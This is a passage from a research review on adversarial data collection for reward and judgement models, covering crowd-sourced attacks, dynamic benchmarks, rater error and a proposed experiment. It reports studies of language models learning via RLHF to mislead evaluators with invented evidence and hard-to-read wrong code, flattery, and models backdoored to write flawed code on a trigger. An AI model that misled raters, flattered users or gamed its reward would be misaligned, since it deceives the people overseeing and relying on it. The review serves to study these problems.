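Training a model on errors that raters have confirmed will probably improve it on similar texts, but may not improve it on texts that nobody wrote to fool it. Two of the projects in which people attacked a judgement model compared adversarial training with training on the same amount of ordinary data, and neither found a benefit on ordinary inputs. Facebook's classifier did worse on ordinary offensive messages than its comparison model, and Redwood's injury classifier missed as many injuries in ordinary texts as before.

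Researchers ran the most careful comparisons in 2021, on question answering and textual inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models were far smaller than current reward models. These tasks also mostly have right answers that people agree on, so the results are only indirect evidence about models of offensiveness or preference.

### A randomised comparison in question answering

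Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, had 741 crowdworkers write questions about short Wikipedia passages and highlight the answers. They randomly assigned the workers to three groups. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model to fool. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions about a passage. The first two groups also got 15 cents for each question the model got wrong, which could double their pay. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions on the same 10,000 passages.

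The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. If BERT had failed on two of the five questions about a passage, the first set included those two. The second included two of the five chosen at random, whether or not they had fooled BERT, and the third included two questions about the same passage from the workers who had no model to fool. All three sets therefore covered the same passages in the same proportions. The researchers did the same for ELECTRA and trained several models on each set.

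Training on adversarial questions helped on other adversarial questions. An earlier project had produced a test designed to fool BERT. Another model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer to 30% of that test's questions after training on questions that fooled BERT, and to 20% after training on ordinary ones. But ordinary questions were usually the better training data for 12 datasets from other sources, including biomedical questions, school textbooks and trivia. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 after training on ordinary questions, by more than 10 percentage points on six of them.

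A developer would normally add new questions to existing data, so the researchers tried that too. The table gives the percentage of questions RoBERTa answered exactly right after training on 23,100 existing questions plus the new ones. SQuAD and NewsQA are ordinary reading tests. DROP requires arithmetic, and its makers also collected its questions adversarially.

| New questions | Test written to fool RoBERTa | SQuAD | NewsQA | DROP |
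|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 61.9 | 38.6 | 37.2 |
| Ordinary | 16.1 | 66.6 | 44.2 | 40.2 |
| Random selection from the attacks on BERT | 24.6 | 65.3 | 41.6 | 46.5 |
| Only those that fooled BERT | 25.2 | 58.2 | 33.9 | 43.3 |

Adding only the successful attacks to the training data made RoBERTa worse on SQuAD and NewsQA than adding nothing. Adding a random selection of attempts, including failed ones, helped nearly as much on the adversarial test, and brought scores on SQuAD and NewsQA much closer to those from adding ordinary questions. A developer who pays for an adversarial search should therefore keep the failed attempts as well.

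The questions that fooled BERT probably had too unbalanced a mix of types. In samples of 1,130 questions, they included only 159 "who" questions and 50 "when" questions, compared with 220 and 148 from workers who had no model to beat. BERT was presumably good at names and dates, so workers looking for a bonus asked about other things, and a model trained only on the questions that fooled BERT saw fewer of these common questions.

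Wrong labels may have contributed. Kaushik and colleagues had other people check only about a fifth of the questions, and discarded a worker's entire output if at least 20% of those checked were wrong. Some mistakes will have got through, and they would be more common among the questions that "fooled" the model.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace, Williams and colleagues thought a single round was too short a test. For *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, they ran 20 rounds of textual inference on only ten passages from old books. Workers wrote statements that did or did not follow from a passage. One group wrote without a model to fool, a second tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

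Each group wrote 550 statements a round, or 11,000 in all. At least three other people labelled every statement without seeing the writer's label. The researchers kept a statement if all three agreed, or if four out of five agreed after two more people had labelled it. This left 7,684 statements from the group with no model, 7,102 from the attacks on the fixed model and 6,911 from the attacks on the updated one. The researchers trained the final models on all of these, including the statements that had not fooled a model.

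For the main test, the researchers and five outside experts wrote 1,000 new statements about the same passages, without trying to fool a model. They dropped 21 on which too few crowdworkers chose the intended label. The model trained on attacks against the updated model got 84.4% of the rest right. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter got about 79% right. People got 93.2% right.

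Ordinary statements gave the best results for the first four rounds. Their benefit then levelled off, while adversarial statements kept helping and eventually overtook them. The statements written to fool the updated model were longer and more varied, and they contained fewer clues to the label. A model given the statement but not the passage could predict the label correctly 70% of the time for these statements, compared with 75% for ordinary ones.

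The data also helped ALBERT, a different kind of model that nobody had attacked. Its accuracy was 83.1% when trained on ordinary statements, 84.6% when trained on attacks on the fixed model, and 85.8% when trained on attacks on the updated one. Some of the benefit therefore came from having people try to beat a model, and some from updating that model.

### What could explain the difference

The two experiments differ in so many ways that no single one can take the credit:

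| | Question answering | Textual inference |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1 | 20 |
| Passages in a training set | About 3,400 for the BERT sets | 10 |
| Training examples per passage | About 3 | About 700 |
| Examples checked by other people | About a fifth | All |
| Adversarial examples used | Successes only, or a random selection | All that passed the check |
| Main test of wider benefit | 12 datasets from other sources | Expert statements about the same passages |

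The number of rounds could explain both results, since ordinary data was also better early in the longer experiment. But each round added more data as well as a new model, so the amount of data could also be the explanation. When there are hundreds of statements about each passage, the common kinds may already be well covered, so an unusual statement helps more than another common one. If there are only three questions about each passage, each unusual question replaces a typical one.

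Label quality could matter just as much, since only the longer experiment checked every example.

The difference may come more from the tests than from the training. Wallace and colleagues intended their expert statements to be challenging, so these may resemble adversarial examples more than everyday text. Training on adversarial questions also helped on that sort of test in the other experiment. Nobody tested the 20-round model on new passages, so it is unknown whether the benefit it showed on new statements about familiar passages would extend to unfamiliar ones.

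This suggests that adversarial data is most promising for a judgement model when the task is narrow and the developer can collect many examples. A filter for one kind of threat comes closer to meeting these conditions than a reward model that scores answers on every subject.

### Why progress can stall

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) works out mathematically how far repeated searching could reduce a model's errors. It assumes that a perfect classifier exists, that searchers find all of the current model's errors, and that training produces a model that is wrong on at most a share ε of whatever data it receives. Each new model learns from an equal mixture of the original data and the errors of every earlier model, and all the models vote at the end.

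Suppose ε is 1% and the original data is representative. The first model is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. Those errors make up half of the second model's training data. Even if all of the second model's mistakes fall in that half, it is wrong on at most 2% of the inputs the first model gets wrong. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 2% of 1% of inputs, or 0.02%. The same reasoning gives at most 0.03% for the first and third models and 0.06% for the second and third. A majority vote fails only when at least two of the models are wrong, so it fails on at most the sum of these, or 0.11% of inputs. In general, the error after three rounds is at most a constant times ε².

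Further rounds may not improve on this much, because a later model can repeat mistakes that earlier rounds had corrected. The tenth model's data consists of ten equal parts: the original data and nine sets of errors. A model that is wrong on 1% of the whole could be wrong on 10% of one part. Shirali and colleagues prove that, however many rounds there are and however the developer weights the data and the votes, the final error is still at least ε²/8 in some cases.

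With ε at 1%, that is 0.00125%, about 90 times lower than 0.11%. Later rounds could therefore help a lot in some cases, although the theory doesn't guarantee that the errors will disappear. The researchers also simulated the process on a set of small photographs and a textual inference dataset, keeping only examples that a model had labelled correctly, so that zero error was possible. The vote's average error fell at first but never reached zero.

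Real searchers find only a few hundred of the errors in a round, so it may take many more than three rounds to get the same benefit. That would be consistent with the slow gains over 20 rounds in the textual inference experiment. The guarantee for three rounds also applies to the models' vote, but developers usually keep only the latest model.

In theory, the results are worse when some labels are random, as they might be for texts that divide raters. Suppose 5% of texts have labels set by a coin toss, and the model is wrong on 1% of the others. It will disagree with the label on about half of those texts (2.5% of all texts) and on 1% of the rest (0.95% of all texts). Almost three-quarters of the errors found are then texts whose labels no model could predict. Shirali and colleagues show that if the share of random labels is larger than ε, such texts can make up a substantial part of the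 training data, and the model may get worse on everything else.

The researchers also propose a more complex design. The developer runs three rounds and combines the three models by vote. The developer then adds the errors of that vote to the data for a second set of three rounds, and the errors of both votes to the data for a third set. A vote among the three sets' verdicts decides the final verdict. This reduces the error to a constant times ε³, but it takes nine consecutive rounds of searching, and nine models have to judge every input. The researchers had hoped that the second layer would square the error again, to ε⁴, but they proved that it can't guarantee this.

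### Test sets built against one model

Adversarial examples also make a convenient test, because they are difficult and people have already labelled them, but the test is unfair to the model that the searchers attacked. Suppose two classifiers each get 900 of 1,000 comments right and make their mistakes independently. On a test made of the first one's 100 errors, the first scores 0% and the second about 90%, although they are equally good. If the second makes half of the same errors, it still scores 50%.

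Some experimental evidence, which Bowman helped produce, supports his warning against using such examples as a fixed benchmark. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 language models in turn to remove the easy examples from four datasets. For each model, a program trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the texts and removed the examples that the classifiers usually got right.

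Filtering with a stronger model left a harder test. On one textual inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. Guessing would score about 33%. The scores were so close together that a few examples could change the ranking, and the order of the models varied with which model did the filtering. That model nearly always fell several places in the ranking on the test it had filtered. Human annotators also agreed less on the remaining examples, so the ranking depended on the most disputed labels.

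The evidence on tests that people wrote is weaker, because there are few of them. In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, the searchers attacked a version of RoBERTa. When Phang and colleagues trained various models on ordinary data and tested them on those rounds, most did about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa did clearly worse. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the attacked model to measure how difficult a test is. To compare two reward models fairly, a developer can have the same people attack both, as Redwood did with its classifiers.

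An adversarial test also loses its force as models improve. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2025), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a score called AdvScore to track this. It uses a method from educational testing in which the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(γ(β − θ))

where β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the difficulty of the question, and γ measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak answerers. The method estimates all three from many people's and models' answers. The score of a question is then

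AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here μ is the probability that a skilled person gets the question right minus the probability that a skilled model does. The score is lower if experts differ in how likely they are to get the question right (δ), which may mean that it is ambiguous. The score is higher if the question is informative about skill (κ).

If skilled people get a question right 90% of the time and skilled models 60%, μ, the difference, is 0.3. With δ at 0.1 and κ at 0.5, the score is 0.41. If the next generation of models reaches 85%, the score falls to 0.07. Once models do better than people, the score is negative.

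Sung and colleagues scored four datasets with models from 2020 to 2024. TrickMe, a set of trivia questions, had the highest score in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. A fact-checking set and a set of two-step general knowledge questions had negative scores from 2022 onwards. The score of their own set of 182 questions fell least and was 0.31 with the 2024 models, but they had collected it in 2023, when the models to beat were more recent. Its score may well be lower with newer models.

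Using AdvScore for a judgement model would require some care, because its notion of "skill" makes sense when a question has a right answer. If the majority's verdict on whether a comment is offensive counts as the right answer, a rater who recognises an insult that most people miss will appear unskilled.

### An experiment that would settle it for reward models

Several recent studies have done parts of the necessary experiment. The closest, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026), trained reward models against automated attacks, such as typing errors, word swaps and irrelevant sentences inserted into a response, and tested them on both these and other attacks. Training against one attack often gave little protection from the rest. Combining methods protected better and also improved accuracy on ordinary data, and chatbots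 trained with the resulting reward models exploited them less. But the attacks were small changes to existing responses, and no people took part in the search.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeatedly trained a chatbot against a reward model and then trained a new reward model on the chatbot's latest replies. A larger reward model labelled the replies in place of human raters. The results improved, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third iteration, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping the data from all iterations worked much better than the alternatives, as one would expect if reward models forget. Part of the improvement could be due to having more labels, because the study had no comparison in which the same number of extra labels were collected on the original chatbot's replies.

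*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares ways of choosing which responses to label when labels are limited, and tests both the reward models and the resulting chatbots. Its best methods beat fixed rules, but they choose among responses that chatbots have already written. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) argues for choosing comparisons by their effect on the final chatbot instead of by how much they improve the reward model. Adversarial examples should also be judged by their effect on the final chatbot.

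A decisive experiment could start with one reward model and ten kinds of request, such as medical questions or complaints to a landlord. The narrow range would allow several hundred examples of each kind. The researchers would assign people at random to four groups:

| Group | Source of the new pairs of responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | A chatbot writes both responses |
| Ordinary writing | People write or edit responses with no model to beat |
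| Fixed target | People try to make the original reward model prefer the worse response |
| Updated target | The same, but the researchers retrain the reward model after each round |

The second group is necessary because human-written text may help just by being different from a chatbot's. Without that group, the researchers couldn't tell this benefit from the benefit of the attack.

Ten rounds of 500 pairs would give each group 5,000 pairs. That should be enough to show an effect, since Bukharin and colleagues improved a reward model with about 1,000 pairs from an automated search. Three raters would compare the responses in every pair without knowing which group it came from or how the reward model had scored it. Rejected pairs would count towards the budget, because otherwise the adversarial groups would use more labels to get their usable examples. Training would use every pair that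 passed the check, including failed attacks. The researchers could also train a model on the successful attacks alone, which would need no extra labels.

Writing a good attack takes longer than comparing two replies, so the same number of labels costs more to collect from attacks. The researchers should also record the hours worked in each group and compare the models at equal total spending, for example by giving the first group more pairs.

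The first test would use new human comparisons on ordinary requests from real users, both of the ten kinds and of other kinds. If two reward models disagree on a tenth of the test pairs, about 2,000 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of 2 percentage points.

For the second test, new searchers would attack all the final models during the same weeks without knowing which was which. The test would measure the time per confirmed error, with separate figures for serious errors. Automated attacks that no group had trained on could extend the test, but they would need to search for a long time, because Tamber and colleagues found that models can look more robust than they are when the search is too short.

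In the third test, the researchers would train identical chatbots against each reward model, several times each, and save them at intervals. People would compare the saved chatbots' replies with the original chatbot's, which would show when overoptimisation sets in. The best reward model is the one whose chatbot people like most at its peak, and a decline that starts later would be a further advantage.

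The labelling is affordable. Liu and colleagues estimated that each of their human-labelled pairs cost between $0.10 and $0.70. At those prices, the 60,000 training labels would cost between $6,000 and $42,000. The searchers' pay and the tests would be extra. Their team of fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so a team of that size would need 20 to 30 weeks to label the training set.

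If the updated-target group's reward model produced the best chatbot at equal cost and performed no worse on ordinary requests, developers would have good reason to pay for adversarial searches. If the reward model did better only against new searchers using the same methods, it would mainly have learned to resist that kind of attack.

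## What this kind of search finds and what it misses

A crowd can find an error in a judgement model only if somebody thinks of a text that triggers it and raters can see that the model's verdict is wrong. Many of the errors that models make with high confidence meet both conditions. Crowds miss others because nobody would write the text, because the raters make the same mistake as the model, or because the error shows only when somebody compares thousands of verdicts. A larger or better-paid crowd would find some of these, but not most.

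### Errors within a crowd's reach

People are good at finding errors that depend on what a text implies. Readers easily infer what a text leaves unsaid, so a searcher can imply an injury that the model fails to detect but a rater recognizes. Redwood's contractors did this by writing that a timer ran out.

Odd context is also easy to exploit. Anyone who adds "if you're in a hurry" to a question about running a red light already knows that the detail excuses nothing, so a single query can reveal the error. When a model relies on particular words, people can avoid them, because any speaker of a language knows many ways to make the same point. They can also use a misleading word on purpose, as the annotators did when they built hateful sentences around "love".

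Unlike uncertainty sampling, such a search isn't limited to texts on which the model is unsure.

People miss some findable errors because of how they search. When Ziegler and colleagues tried the contractors' tools themselves, they found more direct injuries, partly because they used different heuristics. Better training would probably help, as would more searchers, as long as they didn't all use the same heuristics.

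### How common the errors are

A successful attack proves that an error exists but gives almost no information about how often it occurs. The story with the exploding eyes got past Redwood's final classifier, but a million ordinary stories might contain nothing like it. To estimate the error rate, someone has to label a random sample of ordinary inputs, and the sample has to be very large if errors are rare.

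Redwood's sample of 100,033 snippets contained 2,447 injurious ones, and each classifier missed two or three of them. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.30% for two misses, and from about 0.03% to 0.36% for three. The upper limit for two misses is about thirty times the lower limit, and even with no misses the interval would extend to 0.15%.

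Suppose the original classifier misses 0.08% of injurious snippets and retraining halves this to 0.04%. The number of injurious snippets needed to test each classifier is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With independent samples, n is about 59,000. Since only 2.4% of ordinary snippets are injurious, people would have to label about 2.4 million for each classifier. At the price Redwood assumed for random sampling, $10,000 for 30,000 sentences, that would cost about $800,000 per classifier.

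Testing both classifiers on the same snippets requires fewer snippets. In the best case, where retraining fixes half the errors and creates no new ones, about 20,000 injurious snippets would be enough. People would also need to label only the snippets on which the two classifiers disagree, because the others can't affect the comparison.

To reduce the work further, Ziegler and colleagues suggest a statistical method called adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. A program could start with texts that describe injuries, keep the tenth with the lowest scores, make new variants of those, and again keep the lowest tenth. If three such rounds bring the scores below the threshold, the estimated miss rate is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 0.1%. The variants must stay as typical of ordinary stories as the originals, and people must check that they still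 describe injuries. This makes the method harder to use on text than on problems where a program can compute the right answer.

Adding raters who carefully label random inputs would help to measure the error rate, but adding searchers would not, because their success depends on their effort and skill. Even so, raters may miss errors when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on checking AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. It also cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

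If an employer pays raters only for the errors they catch, the bonus for each one must rise as errors become rarer. Suppose a careful check takes 10 cents' worth of effort. If 1 output in 100 contains an error, the bonus must be at least $10. If 1 in 10,000 does, it must be at least $1,000. Mixing in texts with known errors could keep the raters alert more cheaply, and would also show how many errors they miss.

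### Texts that nobody would write

A text of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible versions. People search the tiny fraction that makes sense, which is also where most training data comes from. The gibberish that beat GPT-5's answers was outside that fraction, and even a crowd a thousand times larger would have been very unlikely to write it.

A model can have such errors and still make no mistakes in a large random test. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and others with two spheres, one inside the other, in a space of many dimensions. They trained a neural network on a million points to tell which sphere a point lay on, and it made no errors on 10 million random points. But the boundary it learned was an ellipsoid that, along most of its axes, lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so some points on the spheres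 were on the wrong side of the boundary.

A program can find errors like these by following the gradient. It calculates how the model's output would change if each number in the input changed slightly, moves the input a little in the most damaging direction, and repeats. Each step uses information about every part of the input at once, which a person guessing at changes doesn't have. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so attacks on text need other methods.

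Developers can also train a model on the examples such a program finds. The essay describes how Madry and others did this with a classifier of handwritten digits. Afterwards, the program had to make larger changes to an image to fool the classifier, and these also changed what people would see. For example, the program erased part of the loop of a 9 to make the classifier read it as a 7 or a 4.

That method assumes that a small enough change leaves the right answer unchanged. A commenter on the essay pointed out that this assumption doesn't work for judgements about how good a situation is, because the developer would have to ask people about arbitrary cases, which is slow and expensive. People are therefore still needed to judge the readable texts that a program finds, even texts they could never have found themselves. The commenter also worried that human judgement might have adversarial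 examples too.

Some evidence from images suggests that an attack on a good model can also work on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained classifiers to resist small changes and then searched for changes that would still fool them. On a scale where two typical photographs differ by about 130, the changes they found, of size 30 or less, also altered what people saw when they looked at a picture for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of size 30 had no effect. The people had very little time, so a careful rater might not make the same mistakes.

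### Mistakes that raters share with the model

If a reward model and the raters prefer the same wrong answer, the search records no error. Paying searchers to find such answers doesn't help, because the raters will reject the claim that they are wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers harder to spot. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the text. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and students had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test cases.

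The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences and with one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in share of answers accepted | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
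|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the problems had not become harder. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

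The evaluators had good reason to try. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one, and between $1 and $9 for a verdict on a program. They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. Higher pay might have made them try harder, but lack of effort wasn't obviously the problem.

Adding raters can make a majority vote less accurate. If each rater independently has a 65% chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority of three accepts it 72% of the time and a majority of 25 accepts it 94% of the time. If the chance is 48%, roughly the figure for programs, a majority of three is hardly better than one person.

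### What has been found since

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training program had cut the texts so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were given none of the text. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

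Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, this time supplying the full texts, using a newer language model, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the full texts but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text was therefore a large part of the problem, but perhaps not all of it.

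The researchers didn't repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that the training program had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, which could also have affected the results.

Wen's team defended the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique. They said that many companies' training software also cuts texts short, and that withholding the text from the reward model imitated raters who have no time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentioned neither feature.

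The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it weakens the evidence about raters less. Raters who had the text in front of them and money at stake still accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. People searching for errors would have had the same trouble with those answers, however the model came to write them.

Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. It also cites Sharma and others' analysis of Anthropic's preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's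 beliefs. A reward model that favours flattery may therefore be predicting its raters' preferences correctly.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score above 80%. In a simulated marketplace, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

### How to check verdicts that everyone agrees on

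The most direct remedy is to check a random sample of the texts on which the raters and the model agree, using a slower or more reliable method. Wen and colleagues could measure their evaluators' mistakes because other people had worked out the answers to the questions without a time limit, and because each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests. If 5% of agreed verdicts are wrong, checking 200 should find about ten errors. For factual answers, giving raters more time and a search engine, like Skywork's annotators, may be enough.

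It would be cheaper to detect misleading answers from inside the language model. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model's output is bad. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs in response to a trigger. The probe did little better than guessing on Wen's model.

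The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the problem as one of designing better procedures for human judgement. Its research agenda *Cognitive Science* defines systematic human error to include limited attention, biases, faulty reasoning and moral blind spots. The agenda assumes that the quality of an output is knowable in principle and that the model being trained knows more about the task than its raters do. The first assumption excludes many of the cases that divide raters.

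AISI asks whether it would help to give more weight to confident raters, pool several people's answers, let raters talk before they decide, or give them more time. It also proposes letting raters question the model, consult weaker AI systems, or watch two copies of the model debate, with one pointing out flaws in the other's case. Each has a possible weakness. For example, raters may ignore an AI assistant or trust it too much. In earlier experiments with human debaters, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

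Raters' confidence may be a poor guide to their accuracy where they need help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made mistakes without any visible sign of failure. Participants often missed these mistakes but were still highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a mistake but misread it. Weighting judgements by confidence would give such people more influence.

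The agenda is a list of questions, so it has no results yet. In February 2026, AISI announced the first 60 grants from its wider Alignment Project, whose total funding had reached £27 million.

### Judgements that need an expert

A crowd can also fail because it doesn't know enough. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two research proposals experienced AI safety researchers would prefer. On the final set of 92 pairs, researchers agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and nearly all the others scored within the range expected from guessing.

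The 77% applies only to pairs that the researchers had selected for clear answers. An AI model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each prompt, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time, so discussion alone didn't help. But among judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have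 appeared in 40 of 166.

That researcher's preference became the correct answer. To estimate agreement, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from the two researchers who hadn't discussed it with the first one. This let them include pairs in which no other researcher had scored both proposals. Agreement was 83% when they used only pairs that another researcher had scored in full, but that covered just 50 of the 92 pairs.

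With so few pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 is at the edge of that range, and as the best of 19 models it might have been lucky. But its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and by a similar amount in a different format, so it probably has some real ability. It scored highest, at 69%, on pairs of proposals written for different prompts. When two proposals shared a prompt, models tended to choose the one that answered it better, despite instructions not to focus on that.

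Would more experts have been enough? Suppose every pair has a better proposal and each expert independently picks it with probability a. Two experts then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 53% between two judges implies that each is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% implies 87%. About 20 experts who are each right 62% of the time would have to vote on each pair for the majority to be right 87% of the time. A crowd of people who can't tell which proposal is better would do no better than chance at any size, and could do worse if they all preferred the more fluent one.

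More money would solve only part of the problem. From transcripts of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of disagreements to misreading and 9% to not knowing about earlier work. More careful or better-informed raters could avoid these, but another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrow fields. For some disagreements, the only convincing check would be to carry out the research.

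### Patterns across many verdicts

Some errors can't be seen in any single text. Sparrow's bias on questions about social groups showed up only when researchers combined its answers. When Chandna and colleagues repeated Wen's experiment, they noticed that the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of their answers. Any one of those answers could have been right, so a rater who saw it alone had no reason to be suspicious.

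Testing for a small average bias requires matched texts. Suppose a reward model scores a reference letter 0.1 higher on average when it is about a man. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that people would prefer the man's letter 52.5% of the time, which nobody would notice in one comparison. A program could swap the names in 1,000 letters and average the differences in score. If the individual differences have a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard error of about 0.03, so a bias of 0.1 would be easy to detect. More people looking for single bad verdicts would still miss it, but a large crowd could help if researchers gave people matched texts and analysed their answers together.

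*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a related danger in research done by AI systems. Each result may be correct within its stated uncertainty, but the uncertainties may be correlated. If 20 safety tests each have an independent 5% chance of being misleading, there is practically no chance that all 20 are, but if they rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be 5%. Checking the tests one at a time would not reveal the difference, so somebody has to examine what they have in common.

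A crowd is also unlikely to find behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, because someone would have to guess the trigger. A probe of the model's internal activity can sometimes detect such behaviour.
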